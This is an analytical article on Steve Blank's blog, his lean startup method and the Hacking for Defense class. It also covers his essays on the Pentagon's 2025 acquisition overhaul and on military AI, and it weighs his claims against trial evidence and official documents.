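# Steve Blank's blog on startups, defense innovation and military AI

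## Steve Blank, his blog and the Hacking for Defense class

Steve Blank is a retired Silicon Valley entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University and has written the blog steveblank.com since 2009. He is best known for the lean startup, a method of building a company by testing guesses about customers and products cheaply and early, and changing course when the guesses prove wrong. Since 2016, much of the blog has also covered the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Blank argues that the Pentagon should find and buy technology the way startups develop it. He first tried to show how in Hacking for Defense, a class he started at Stanford in 2016 with two former Army colonels.

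Before his startup career, Blank spent four years as an Air Force electronics technician and worked on fighter jets in Thailand late in the Vietnam War, according to a 2018 report in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces. *Get Out of the Building* (Hackford, 2020), a profile for the Computer History Museum, describes his next job at ESL, a Silicon Valley company that built intelligence systems for the Cold War, where he trained people to maintain an Army eavesdropping system. He left because he would never have any influence over what ESL built. He then worked at eight startups, including the software company E.piphany, and retired in 1999. His book *The Four Steps to the Epiphany* launched the lean startup movement, according to his biography at the Gordian Knot Center, a Stanford center for national security innovation that he cofounded in 2021.

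Blank also advised the Pentagon as a volunteer on the Defense Business Board, a panel of business people who counsel the secretary of defense. In December 2020 the acting secretary, Christopher Miller, dismissed about half the board and brought in allies of President Trump. Blank kept his seat but resigned, writing in his letter that replacing members with "political partisans" had put the nation's safety at risk (Blank, 2020). Party loyalty is therefore unlikely to explain his later approval of the second Trump administration's 2025 overhaul of Pentagon buying.

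The blog's categories suggest that it is still mainly for founders. In June 2026 its sidebar listed 330 posts under Customer Development (Blank's name for his part of the lean method), 133 under corporate and government innovation, 50 under National Security and 9 under China. Blank files many posts under several categories, so the counts overlap. The sidebar also listed about 55,700 subscribers, but this understates the reach of the defense essays, some of which trade outlets such as DefenseScoop and The Cipher Brief have republished. Blank usually ends an essay with a short list headed "Lessons Learned", which is also the name of his students' final talks. Blank (2020), in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2020 Lesson Learned Presentations*, writes that these talks, unlike investor pitches, describe how the students discovered that what they believed on the first day was wrong.

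### The lean startup method

Blank's premise is that a startup is not a small version of a large company. A large company carries out a business model it already knows, while a startup is still searching for one, so a business plan written on day one is a set of untested guesses. Blank names three tools for the search in *It only took 20 years, but the Strategic Management Society now Believes*, the text of an award acceptance speech. The first is the Business Model Canvas, a one-page chart by Alexander Osterwalder with nine boxes for the founders' assumptions about customers, product, costs, revenue and so on. The second is customer development, which means testing those assumptions by interviewing possible customers. The third is agile engineering, which means building the product in small steps so that the founders can settle a question with each version.

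Teams use the tools in a loop. A team writes an assumption in a box and works out what must be true if it is right. Then it talks to people who would know. Blank's target for teams in his Stanford course is 10 to 15 interviews a week (Blank, 2026, *Lean Launch Pad 2026 @ Stanford*). Meanwhile, the team builds a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version that can test an assumption with real users. If the evidence goes against the assumption, the team changes that part of the model, which founders call a pivot, and repeats the process. It may also conclude that there is no business and stop.

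Blank first taught the Stanford course, Lean LaunchPad, in 2011. That year the National Science Foundation adopted it as the Innovation Corps, or I-Corps, to train scientists who wanted to commercialize their research. I-Corps later spread to the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. By 2026 it had trained 3,251 teams and produced more than 1,400 startups.

A government agency has no revenue, however, and Pentagon teams told Blank that the standard canvas did not fit their work. So he, Osterwalder and Pete Newell, a retired Army colonel, produced the Mission Model Canvas. Blank describes five changes. The revenue box becomes mission achievement, where the team must define success. Customers become beneficiaries, a wider group that can include soldiers, support units and Congress. Cost structure becomes the mission's budget, sales channels become deployment, and customer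 relationships become "buy-in/support", meaning the people whose consent the project needs. The other four boxes are unchanged.

The change to the revenue box is the difficult one. A founder who is wrong about customers finds out when they don't pay, but an agency has no such automatic signal. The canvas requires a team to write down its measure of success, but someone must still choose that measure and judge whether the project met it.

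### What trials of the method found

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues have run the most careful tests of this kind of training. They published their first trial, run with 116 startups in Milan in 2016, as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* in 2020. They then ran three more in Milan, Turin and London. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) pools all four trials, which included 759 firms.

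The trials' design affects what their results imply about Blank. In every trial, both groups attended the same number of sessions and learned the same tools, including the Business Model Canvas, interviews and surveys. Instructors let the control group use these tools as they liked, but taught the treated group to state a theory of why the business should work, derive hypotheses that could prove false, and use each interview or experiment to test one of them. One London entrepreneur who sold consumer electronics theorized that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted a problem solved. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and these sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

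Treated founders were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project during the study (34 percent of all the firms did so), and they stopped about 2.7 weeks sooner on average. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit because it saves money and effort that would have gone into weak ideas. That is plausible, though nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned. In the 2020 trial, treated founders also made more radical changes of course. In the larger sample, they were instead more likely to make exactly one such change and less likely to make more than two.

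They also earned about €7,000 more than the control group, but this is the weakest of the findings. Average revenue was under €16,000, many firms earned nothing, and one took in almost €1.5 million. Of the four individual trials, only Turin's showed a revenue difference that chance would not easily explain.

So the trials support one part of Blank's method, stating a hypothesis before asking people about it. They can't show that the canvas and the interviews work better than a business plan, because every group used them. All the participants were also firms seeking revenue, which the Mission Model Canvas leaves out.

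*The Lean Startup Method* (Leatherbee and Katila, 2020) studied a version closer to Blank's own, following 152 I-Corps teams. The steps of the method led from hypotheses through interviews to a settled business idea, as he describes, although team members with business degrees tended to resist it. Teams that engaged more with the method also performed better over the next 18 months, but this is a correlation, and more capable teams may have done more of the work. Leatherbee and Katila thank Blank and Osterwalder for discussing the research design and the interpretation of the findings. Such acknowledgments are normal, but this one shows that the study most relevant to Blank's version was not independent of him.

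### How Hacking for Defense began and works

Newell had directed the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, a unit that found quick solutions to problems troops reported from Iraq and Afghanistan. After leaving the Army, he and Joe Felter, another former colonel, started BMNT, a Palo Alto firm that helps government agencies define their problems. One of Blank's students told him he should meet Newell. Newell recalled in 2021 on Acquisition Talk, a podcast about defense buying, that a 20-minute coffee turned into three hours at a whiteboard, where each man drew his own method and the two drawings were almost identical.

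The class depends on the one difference between Blank's approach and Newell's. Blank's students arrived with ideas, whereas Newell started with somebody else's problem and asked whether it was real and important enough to spend money on. BMNT was then running an exercise in which Stanford students, recruited over spring break, reworked Pentagon problems into problems with a commercial equivalent. It went well, but the founders saw no way to repeat it during term. Then a student with no military background said they would have taken it as a class.

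In the class that followed, a military or intelligence agency sponsors each problem and a small team of students works on it for ten weeks. The team fills in a Mission Model Canvas, interviews roughly a hundred people, builds a series of MVPs and reports regularly to instructors, who criticize its reasoning in front of the other teams. Blank wanted the students to learn the lean method while doing a form of national service. He also wanted the sponsors to learn to find out what the problem was before writing a requirement, the official statement of what a system must do.

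Team SwarmShield, from the 2026 Stanford class, shows the kind of shift he is after. The team began with the problem that the military was using expensive interceptors to shoot down cheap drones. Blank (2026) reports in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2026* that by the end, the team had decided the real need was terminal guidance, the steering in the last moments of flight, which would let a cheap throwaway drone find and hit an attacker at night. A small team could work on that technical gap. The team's MVP used an off-the-shelf image-recognition program to detect and track drones.

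An earlier Stanford team, AquaLink, left a fuller record of how it got from a request to a prototype. The medical director of the Navy SEALs wanted a wearable monitor because divers were suffering lasting health effects from long periods under water. The students talked to the divers and learned that many stayed down so long because they got lost. GPS stopped working about four feet below the surface, and ore in the seabed threw off compasses. The team dropped the monitor and designed a GPS buoy that surfaces within ten seconds. Blank says the students qualified as divers in the fourth week, tried prototypes in the Stanford pool, and had a version in testing on a SEAL delivery vehicle by the end of the course.

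Almost every team ends up with a different problem from the one it was given. Newell told Acquisition Talk that he could think of two problems out of 450 that had stayed the same. He took this as a sign of how much the Pentagon spends on solving the wrong problems perfectly. He may be right, but a rate that close to 100 percent reflects the teaching as much as the sponsors. The course teaches students to distrust the problem they receive, and instructors who expect most first guesses to fail will tend to see them fail. A better test would be whether sponsors later acted on the new version of the problem, but the evidence for that is limited to scattered cases.

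### Growth, money and results

Blank counted eleven universities besides Stanford in 2018, more than 35 in 2020, and about 70 in both 2025 and 2026. The last two counts cover different places. Blank (2025), in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2025*, reported more than 70 in the United States, plus others in Britain and Australia, while his 2026 count of 70 included more than 20 in Britain. Representative Sam Liccardo of California gives lower figures for the program run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Liccardo (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, says participation fell from 47 universities in fiscal year 2022 to 33 in 2026, while demand from universities rose. Foreign campuses account for some of the gap between the two men's figures, and schools that teach the course without the Unit's support may account for some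 of it too. Even so, Blank's figures suggest steady growth followed by a plateau, while Liccardo's show a drop of almost a third.

Liccardo wants the program to expand, so he had no reason to understate its size, but he did have reason to describe its results favorably. The findings in his proposed amendment are a sponsor's case for the program rather than an audit.

The interview totals mainly show that students do the assigned work. A target of 10 to 15 interviews a week over ten weeks yields between 100 and 150 per team. At Stanford in 2026, 9 teams with 42 students interviewed 1,132 people, or about 126 per team (Blank's post gives nine teams in one place and eight in another). The average was 138 in 2025, 118 in 2020 and 100 in 2018. These totals don't measure whether the teams asked good questions or understood the answers. Blank complained in 2026 that students using AI tools had begun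 to mistake a polished prototype for an understanding of the problem.

Support from Congress is easier to document. In July 2017 the House adopted an amendment by Representative Daniel Lipinski that would have let the secretary of defense spend up to $15 million on expanding the class, Inside Defense reported. Liccardo says Congress has since appropriated $30 million for expansion. The defense act for 2019 also had a section on evaluating innovation and entrepreneurship courses, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *The Definitive Guide to the Entrepreneurship Agenda*. Neither Blank's recent class posts nor Liccardo's findings cite an independent evaluation of Hacking for Defense that resulted from it.

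Supporters most often mention the companies that came out of the class. Stars and Stripes reported eight in 2018, Acquisition Talk gave 14 in 2021, and Liccardo counts 78, with nearly $500 million in private capital. The best known is Capella Space, from the first Stanford class, which flies small radar satellites that can take images through cloud. Newell recalled a $200,000 investment the day after the course ended, $1.5 million three months later, then a $10 million contract with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and another $45 million by the following year. The students already had the satellite idea when they enrolled. By Newell's account, the class taught them that they were really in the data business, which was a useful lesson but a smaller contribution than founding the company.

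Ethos is a clearer case of the class producing something new. *Steve Blank Was Hacking for Defense Before It Was Cool*, Contreras's article in the business magazine *Inc.*, describes how Andrew Powell, a Stanford business student with no defense experience, took the course in 2019 and worked on how the Air Force could train pilots faster. After more than 100 interviews, his team won an Air Force research contract worth close to $1 million. Ethos now sells to all four military branches, by Contreras's count, and to private firms and sports teams.

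Some of the class's results were not companies. A team working on fake videos gave its results to In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Newell said that In-Q-Tel's own laboratory built a solution two years later, based largely on the students' model. Another team studied how a bomb-disposal organization passed its knowledge to foreign partners and mapped who actually influenced decisions there. It told the sponsor that no technology would help until the organization changed, and the sponsor spent the next year rebuilding its processes. Both stories come from a founder of the class, but they are specific and closer to what Blank originally promised the Pentagon than a funding total is.

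Fielded equipment is scarcer, partly by design. The founders set the class up as "fundamental research", open to publication and to foreign students. In ten weeks, prototypes go no further than level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly a working model in a laboratory. Anything that troops use has to come from work done after the class, and Blank does not count such cases in his posts on the 2025 and 2026 classes.

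Andrew Hunter, a defense technology expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who mentored students in the Georgetown version of the class, said in 2018 that it could have a "real meaningful impact" once thousands of students took it every year. A program spokesperson told Contreras that almost 4,000 had taken it in total, an average of about 400 a year.

### From national service to incubator

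Protests during the Vietnam War had driven classified research out of Stanford and other universities, and Blank says he and Newell were wary of how faculty and students would receive a course with military sponsors. On Acquisition Talk he called those who did object "the noisy folks", defended their right to disagree, and said that most students and faculty liked the idea. Popularity is not an answer to the objection that a university should not do the military's work at all. He gave a better reply to Stars and Stripes, saying that most Americans have had no personal stake in their wars since the draft ended in 1973, and that the engineering students he teaches "don't even know what the government does." On that view, the class has civic value even if its prototypes are never used.

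This argument fitted the course as Blank described it until about 2020, when he compared it to the Peace Corps and Teach for America, but it fits less well now. In 2025 he called the class a "pre-accelerator", after all seven Stanford teams that applied to a Defense Innovation Unit program for new companies got in. In 2026 he wrote that it had "turned into a national security incubator" and that most of its teams form defense companies. He attributes this to the Pentagon now buying from startups and to abundant venture capital for defense. He told Contreras that a military incubator had never been the goal.

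Some of the course's instructors and sponsors have commercial interests in what it produces. The 2026 teaching team included the head of Lockheed Martin's venture arm and partners at two investment firms, Shield Capital and America's Frontier Fund. Lockheed Martin and Boeing were among the sponsors. Students who want to start companies benefit from access to investors. But the national service argument was a response to people who did not want students helping the military, and it does not settle whether a university should give course credit for building companies that the instructors' firms might fund.

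## The essays on how the Pentagon buys weapons

In his essays on acquisition, Blank asks the Pentagon to question a problem before anyone writes a requirement for it, as Hacking for Defense teaches students to do. Acquisition covers how the Pentagon decides what it needs, then develops, tests, buys and maintains it.

In *The Red Queen Problem*, Blank (2017) argued that US agencies were working hard only to keep up, because their enemies could now buy drones, satellite navigation and hacking tools that only large states used to have. The agencies had responded with accelerators, hackathons and innovation hubs, which Blank called "innovation theater" because they produced good demonstrations but seldom delivered anything to soldiers. He proposed a six-step pipeline instead. Staff would collect problems and ideas, check who else had the same problem and what solutions already existed, rank the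 results, test the best for six to ten weeks with a Mission Model Canvas, develop those that passed, and hand them to the regular organization.

Blank's 2017 essay did not address the Pentagon's buying rules. One reader commented that Congress controls both the money and the oversight, and that without its commitment innovation would stay in isolated pockets. Blank wrote about the rules in 2025.

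### Sixty years of accounting

Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, puts most of the blame on a budgeting system from 1962. When Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, became secretary of defense, he found that the services were buying weapons that duplicated one another. In the 1950s the Air Force alone had built five types of fighter. The services also hadn't set aside enough money to operate and maintain what they bought. McNamara responded with the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS), in which officials identified threats and gaps, drew up a five-year plan of what the country could afford, and turned it into budgets.

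Blank accepts that this worked well enough while the Soviet Union had an equally slow system. He objects that separate offices grew up around it to handle requirements, testing, contracting and maintenance, with no one person responsible for the result. Officials followed the contracting rules because the system rewarded compliance, and speed of delivery "was on no one's priority list".

Blank puts the time from requirement to delivery at 8 to 16 years, but the stages he lists add up to 8 to 13 years for simpler weapons and 12 to 21 for complex ones. Writing the requirement takes a year or more, laboratory work 3 to 6 years, and a vendor's prototypes another 3 to 4. Production then takes 1 to 2 years for a small first batch, or 5 to 10 for something complex such as a ship or an aircraft. His upper figure is therefore too low, which weakens his case. A speaker on *A New Dawn of Defense Acquisition*,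 a podcast from the venture investor Shield Capital, cited work by Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt that puts the average at 17 years and the range at 7 to 27. The two estimates may count from different starting points, but Blank was not exaggerating the delay.

### What the Pentagon changed in November 2025

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the overhaul in a speech on November 7, 2025. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists the three memorandums behind it, on acquisition, joint requirements and arms sales, along with a longer strategy.

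The main organizational change is the Portfolio Acquisition Executive (PAE). Previously, a program executive officer oversaw a set of separate weapons programs, while other offices controlled much of what those programs depended on. A PAE is responsible for a group of related programs from requirement to maintenance, and can give up some performance to deliver sooner. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Hegseth calling the PAE "the single accountable official". Blank expected the Army's 12 program offices to become six portfolios, and its 46 organizations that wrote requirements to become nine.

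Blank describes the other changes more boldly than the official texts do. He told startups that the Pentagon was telling PAEs to "toss" the federal contracting rules and use Other Transaction Authority (OTA), the legal power to sign agreements that are exempt from most of those rules. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for OTAs for prototypes and follow-on production where they serve "the best interest of the warfighter and the taxpayer", and makes commercial products the default "consistent with statute". Blank also wrote that every critical program would keep two suppliers through initial production. Liang (2025) points out in *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* that this rule applies only "where affordable and appropriate" and that the services can waive it.

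Under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the military services needed the Joint Staff to approve their requirements before they could fund and build a weapon. In the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ended this process and gave the Joint Staff 120 days to rescind the JCIDS manuals. The senior council that used to approve requirements now ranks the military's most important operational problems each year. A new board steers money toward those problems, partly from a new fund called the Joint Acceleration Reserve, and a new engineering office works with industry to run experiments on them.

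The services now decide most of their own requirements. This is faster, but it could lead to duplicate weapons, like the missiles and aircraft McNamara inherited from services that chose for themselves. The new board can change or end a service's requirement only "by exception". Blank tells the McNamara story at length but doesn't mention the risk of duplication under the new system.

In December, Blank (2025) wrote in *The Department of War Directory* that Congress had made the changes law in the annual defense authorization act, and called them "the Lean Startup plan for the Department of War". But while the two chambers were still negotiating, Liang reported that the Senate's bill endorsed PAEs and the House's bill did not mention them. Both bills would have let traditional defense companies, which Blank had said ought to be "very concerned", take part in more OTAs.

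### The budgeting system survived

The Pentagon still uses McNamara's system, now called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), though Blank opened his November essay by announcing that the Pentagon had "finally killed the last vestiges" of it. In the requirements memo, Feinberg ordered that all other elements of PPBE "shall continue" alongside the new reserve, a share of the budget that officials hold back and allocate during the yearly PPBE review, beginning with fiscal year 2027.

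The strategy treats budget reform as incomplete. Congress created a commission on PPBE reform in the defense act for 2022, and the commission made 28 recommendations in March 2024. The act for 2025 set up a team to carry out reforms. In the strategy, the Pentagon commits to pursuing the recommendations that would give it more flexibility, including more freedom to move money without asking Congress. Some of the joint requirements process also remains, because section 181 of Title 10, the federal law on the military, still obliges the Joint Staff to validate certain requirements.

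Blank conflated how the Pentagon decides what to ask for with how it allocates money, which the Shield Capital speaker had treated separately. The Pentagon abolished its main joint process for deciding what to ask for but kept its process for allocating money. This matters to the startups Blank was addressing because a PAE that finds a better product halfway through the year may still lack permission to spend another program's money on it. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a newsletter article by people who helped shape the reforms, warns that congressional appropriators have historically resisted giving the Pentagon the flexibility to move money between programs.

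### From applause to criticism

Even in the November essay, Blank called the services' plan to keep starting with requirements the "achilles heel" of the new system. He made this his main subject two months later in *Making the wrong things go faster at the Department of War* (Blank, 2026). The essay compared the reorganization to a private equity firm's takeover of a large company, with new managers, merged divisions and monthly reviews to decide which projects get money. He liked the reviews, especially as a way to kill bad programs early. But he gave "I need drones" as an example of a bad starting point, and he thought that if reviewers start by asking whether a prototype works, or whether troops want it, it is too late to find out that someone asked for the wrong thing.

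Blank wanted every program to start by collecting a wide range of problems. A ten-line summary of each would explain what the problem is, why nobody can solve it now, what a solution would take, and how the Pentagon would pay for it and field it. Staff would merge problems that were really the same and check whether others were symptoms of something deeper. One reader on Blank's site thought this left out an estimate of how much each solution would matter in a war. The objection is fair, because a real and well-described problem may not be important.

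The overhaul had moved closer to Blank's position than he acknowledged. Feinberg told the services to review their own requirements processes and to derive priorities from "operational problem statements". Their first findings were due in early May 2026, with detailed plans about three months later. The strategy also calls for the Pentagon to present operational problems to companies and let them propose solutions. Blank and the Pentagon still differ on who should find the problems. Blank wants people in the field to do it, whereas the joint council derives its list mainly from the national defense strategy and other high-level plans, although the Joint Staff still takes requests from commanders.

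He spelled out how in *Solving Yesterday's Problems Will Kill You* (2026), which proposes a continuous cycle of six steps:

1. Detect: small teams live with operational units and watch how the enemy has changed since last week.
2. Define: they work out each unit's specific problem, since a long-range drone and a small one flown into a platoon call for different defenses.
3. Develop: engineers and companies build a partial solution, about 70 percent of the ideal.
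4. Deploy: the unit gets it within weeks.
5. Assess: the teams measure whether it worked, whether troops used it, and how the enemy responded.
6. Distribute: every other unit facing the threat learns the result before its next fight.

A "fusion cell" attached to each PAE would run the cycle and check the field reports against what industry and the laboratories know. Blank thinks the Pentagon already funds the third and fourth steps well. His 2017 pipeline ended when an organization adopted a product. The cycle's main addition is that the enemy can then adapt to that product.

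His main evidence is the fight against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy also used cheap commercial parts and changed its triggers within weeks of each new American jammer. The United States spent more than $75 billion on the problem, and Blank calls the effort a failure that the Pentagon is now repeating with drones. But in 2017 he wrote that the commands in those wars were "more agile, creative and Lean than any startup", and cited the Rapid Equipping Force, which Newell once led, as proof. Perhaps the units at the front learned quickly while the institution behind them did not. That would support the "distribute" step in particular, but it would also mean that putting problem-finders near the fighting has been tried and was not enough.

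Blank also points to the cost of shooting down a $20,000 drone with a $400,000 Stinger missile. He had given a more extreme example in an interview with The CyberWire (2024), interceptors that cost "a couple million bucks". A defender who spends 20 times as much as the attacker will eventually run out of money or missiles, though a single shot that saves a tanker aircraft is still worth its price. The comparison is a weak argument for better problem discovery, because everybody already knows that the missiles cost too much. The SwarmShield students are a better example, because they started from the same imbalance and identified a specific technical gap.

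Blank doesn't say what the cycle would cost or report any trial of it. He writes that several PAE organizations have begun similar work but doesn't name them. The essay opens and closes with an invitation to a conference on the subject that he hosts with Newell. The conference is free and a nonprofit sponsors it, but Newell's firm, BMNT, would benefit if the Pentagon followed the essay's advice.

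### Going underground

*Nowhere Is Safe* (Blank, 2026), published in April, argued that cheap drones had made everything on the earth's surface a target. The Air Force had given up on hardened aircraft shelters after US bombs destroyed Iraq's in the Gulf War, and planned to scatter its planes among remote bases instead. In the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian attacks hit a radar plane and tankers parked in the open. Blank wanted the military to put command posts, ammunition, fuel and valuable aircraft in shallow tunnels, 15 to 30 feet down, and asked what would happen if the Army could lay 100 meters of prefabricated tunnel in a day. He cited Gaza, where by his account Israel had destroyed only about 40 percent of the tunnels after two and a half years.

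Later in the year, Blank's *Subterranean Warfare* called for a single office under the deputy secretary to shelter US assets and to find and destroy enemy tunnels. He suggested autonomous drills that could reach buried sites such as Iran's nuclear facilities, and named six companies that might supply the equipment, among them Anduril and The Boring Company. In parentheses after the list, he disclosed that he had invested in companies in the field since writing the first essay.

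By that account he had no stake when he first made the argument, but he did when he asked the Pentagon to create an office that would buy such equipment. He doesn't say which companies he owns part of or whether any of the six is among them, so readers can't tell how much to discount the second essay for his interest.

The second essay also contains an objection to the first. Blank explains that when bombs can't reach a buried site, an attacker can seal the entrances and trap everything inside. An enemy could do the same to American aircraft in tunnels. He partly anticipated this in April by asking for alternate exits and redundant portals, but those add cost, and he gives no estimate. In the April essay, he also compares tunnels with the alternatives, arguing that nets give limited protection, concrete bunkers are slow and expensive to build, and drones can find dispersed aircraft. But he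 asks the reader to imagine the tunneling speeds that would make his own option practical, and he reports no trial of them.

### Where the reforms came from

Blank wrote in November 2025 that the changes "implement every piece of good advice" the Pentagon had received and ignored in the past decade. Much of that advice came from others and predated his own. The Section 809 Panel, a group Congress created to simplify acquisition, recommended in 2019 that the Pentagon manage portfolios instead of single programs. The Atlantic Council's commission on defense innovation made a similar proposal in 2023. The PPBE commission then recommended grouping budget lines so that managers could shift money within a portfolio.

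*Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* traces the direct political path to the reforms through Senator Roger Wicker's FORGED Act in December 2024, President Trump's Executive Order 14265 in April 2025 and the SPEED Act, which the two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee introduced that June. The Pentagon wrote its strategy because the executive order required one, and Feinberg's memo followed from a review under the same order. Feinberg doesn't mention Blank in the memo, though officials seldom credit essayists in such documents. Even the idea closest to the lean startup, delivering a basic version and improving it in increments, was already in use inside the Pentagon, where the Space Development Agency was buying its satellites that way.

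Blank may still have had undocumented influence. The Common Mission Project says 75 people, including senior acquisition executives and operational commanders, attended the April 2026 conference, the seventh in a series called Red Queen. The conference was closed to the press and off the record. Blank therefore had access to the officials who were carrying out the reforms, but outsiders can't check which ideas they took from him.

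Blank thought the strategy's plan to retrain acquisition staff through "experiential learning" sounded like a description of Hacking for Defense, and it does resemble the class. But in the same passage he offered to help the Pentagon's acquisition university, which suggests that the university had not yet asked him for help.

His most tangible contribution is a directory of the people who buy for the Pentagon, which helps startups even if no official reads his essays. Unlike prime contractors, the large companies that sell major systems directly to the Pentagon, a new company has no staff who know whom to call. In *How to Sell to the Dept of War*, Blank (2025) announced an October update with 500 more names. Two months later he issued a third edition covering the new PAEs, free online and in print. The directory is also a guide to selling to the Pentagon, and it becomes more useful when a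 reorganization changes everyone's title.

### Objections, and results so far

Critics of the overhaul worry most about money. The Pentagon wants to use fewer of the special accounting standards that let officials see what a contractor's work costs. Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, whom Liang quotes, warned that without them the government could not "meaningfully challenge" overcharging. The Pentagon replies that competition will hold prices down. That works where several companies can make the product, as with small drones.

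This approach works much less well for nuclear missiles. Only one bidder remained for the Sentinel intercontinental missile after Boeing withdrew in 2019, and the program later overran its 2020 cost estimate by 81 percent. An order to have two suppliers would not have produced a second bidder, though defenders of reform can answer that Sentinel went wrong under the old rules. The approach also suits aircraft carriers poorly, because there is no commercial carrier to buy off the shelf and a shipyard can't make a cheap first version and throw it away. Blank partly concedes this when he writes that the old contracting rules were designed for buying carriers.

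OTAs have a mixed record too. Pentagon spending on OTA prototypes has leveled off at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, and Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight says "the jury is still out" on whether they produce better results. They don't necessarily favor newcomers. In August 2025 the Navy gave awards for prototype work on a nuclear-capable cruise missile to four traditional contractors and one nontraditional firm. OTAs may not avoid lawsuits either. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that he could hear Raytheon's challenge to an OTA.

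The strategy returns most oversight of testing from the Pentagon's independent test office to the military services. The Pentagon argues that this removes duplication, and it also promises more test ranges and equipment. But each service will now oversee more of the testing of weapons it wants to buy. The Ground-Based Interceptor is an example of what can go wrong. The Pentagon improved this missile defense system in increments, and it now consists of several combinations of booster and warhead, each with a different test record.

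Blank reported that people from venture capital and private equity now lead Pentagon acquisition, and he used their backgrounds mainly to explain their methods. A reader on his site more bluntly called them "a bunch of vc money managers and a distressed asset liquidator." The strategy commits the Pentagon to regular talks with leading investment firms about its needs and about "opportunities for strategic investments". There is a reasonable case for involving investors, since private money can build factories before Congress pays for them, and former investors may negotiate better deals. But Blank described the politics of the overhaul as a race between private capital and the lobbying money of established contractors. Both sides want Pentagon contracts, and Blank has since invested in one of them.

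Nobody can yet show that the overhaul has sped up delivery. Official accounts from early 2026 describe new offices and lines of authority, and Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* calls the Air Force's changes the first in a series of steps. Weapons that take at least eight years to deliver could not have shown a difference by then, although drones and software might show one sooner. The Pentagon plans to score each portfolio mainly on the time from a validated need to a working capability in the field, according to GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. This measure excludes the time officials spend agreeing on what they need, and a PAE could score well by quickly delivering the wrong thing.

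## The essays on military AI and AI-driven cyberattacks

Blank's writing on AI, like his writing on acquisition, starts from the complaint that the Pentagon is slow to use technology that companies already sell. In October 2020, a Stanford class he taught with two colleagues heard that complaint from leaders of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then responsible for spreading AI through the Pentagon. Jack Shanahan, the general who had run the center, spoke first. Nand Mulchandani, its chief technology officer, spoke at the next session, which Blank summarized at length in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*.

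Mulchandani's staff were building 32 products, but he thought that making them one at a time for an organization of three million people was like "using a peashooter against a tank". He used his colonels and Navy captains as a sales force to find needs that several commands shared. He also wanted a common platform, so that a team at a remote base could write 30 lines of code on top of shared mapping and targeting services, use the program for a month and throw it away. Blank's postscript said that the $106 million contract to build the platform had gone to Deloitte Consulting, with an ellipsis before the name but no other comment.

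The other speaker, Chris Lynch, had founded the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and then Rebellion Defense, a company that sold AI to the Pentagon. He told the students that if the best engineers stayed away, somebody else would decide the ethical limits of military AI. Blank repeated this in his list of lessons. Lynch stood to benefit from recruiting engineers, and his argument assumes that the people who build a system keep some say over its use.

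### The 2022 primer

Blank set out his own view in *Artificial Intelligence is a once-in-a lifetime commercial and defense game changer* in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. He expected software to combine radar, satellite images and radio signals, and to pick out targets that people would miss. Swarms of drones would coordinate their own attacks. In intelligence work, AI would transcribe, translate and sort material that was already overwhelming analysts. He warned that once software does the first sorting, an enemy only has to fool the software, because no human will get the alert.

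Blank also proposed a new decision cycle. Officers traditionally learn to observe, orient, decide and act, which Blank called retrospective because nobody can observe an event until it has happened. In his version the steps are sense, predict, agree and act. AI senses the surroundings, predicts the enemy's next move and proposes a response. A human agrees, and AI then sends instructions to many small autonomous weapons. Sensing also happens after the event, so Blank's real changes were to add prediction and to have the human approve a decision drafted by software instead of making it. He doesn't say how long that person would have to respond, or what they would need to know to refuse.

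The primer's best forecast was that the Pentagon would usually not have the most advanced AI models, although it had once had the best stealth technology. Blank advised it to support open research, collect good data and apply other people's results quickly. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that by 2026 US Central Command was choosing targets in Iran with Anthropic's Claude model, which it used through Palantir's Maven targeting software. They add that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. So the Pentagon had become a customer, as Blank expected, but had not followed his advice on data.

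Blank's 2026 post *Elon Musk Just Gave Europe a Reason to Replace American Technology* discusses the risk that customers could lose access to that technology. He wrote it after the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had personally ordered limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of his Starlink satellite service. Blank admitted that he had thought fears of being cut off were paranoid. Europeans were now asking him what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic cut them off. He answered that AI had made it cheap to copy American software, but he didn't say whose AI the Europeans would use to copy it.

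In the primer, Blank argued mainly that culture, more than technology, keeps the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from adopting AI. He compared them to an agency in the 1980s that knew how to intercept radio and copper wires just as the world moved to fiber. A change of attitude at the top has since partly tested this thesis. In January 2026, a new Pentagon strategy required adoption of the newest models within 30 days of release and created a Barrier Removal Board that could waive internal rules on testing, contracting and hiring. The Pentagon still missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testing staff, as well as security approvals that can take 12 to 18 months. Culture may explain the slow approvals, but it doesn't explain the shortage of computing power well.

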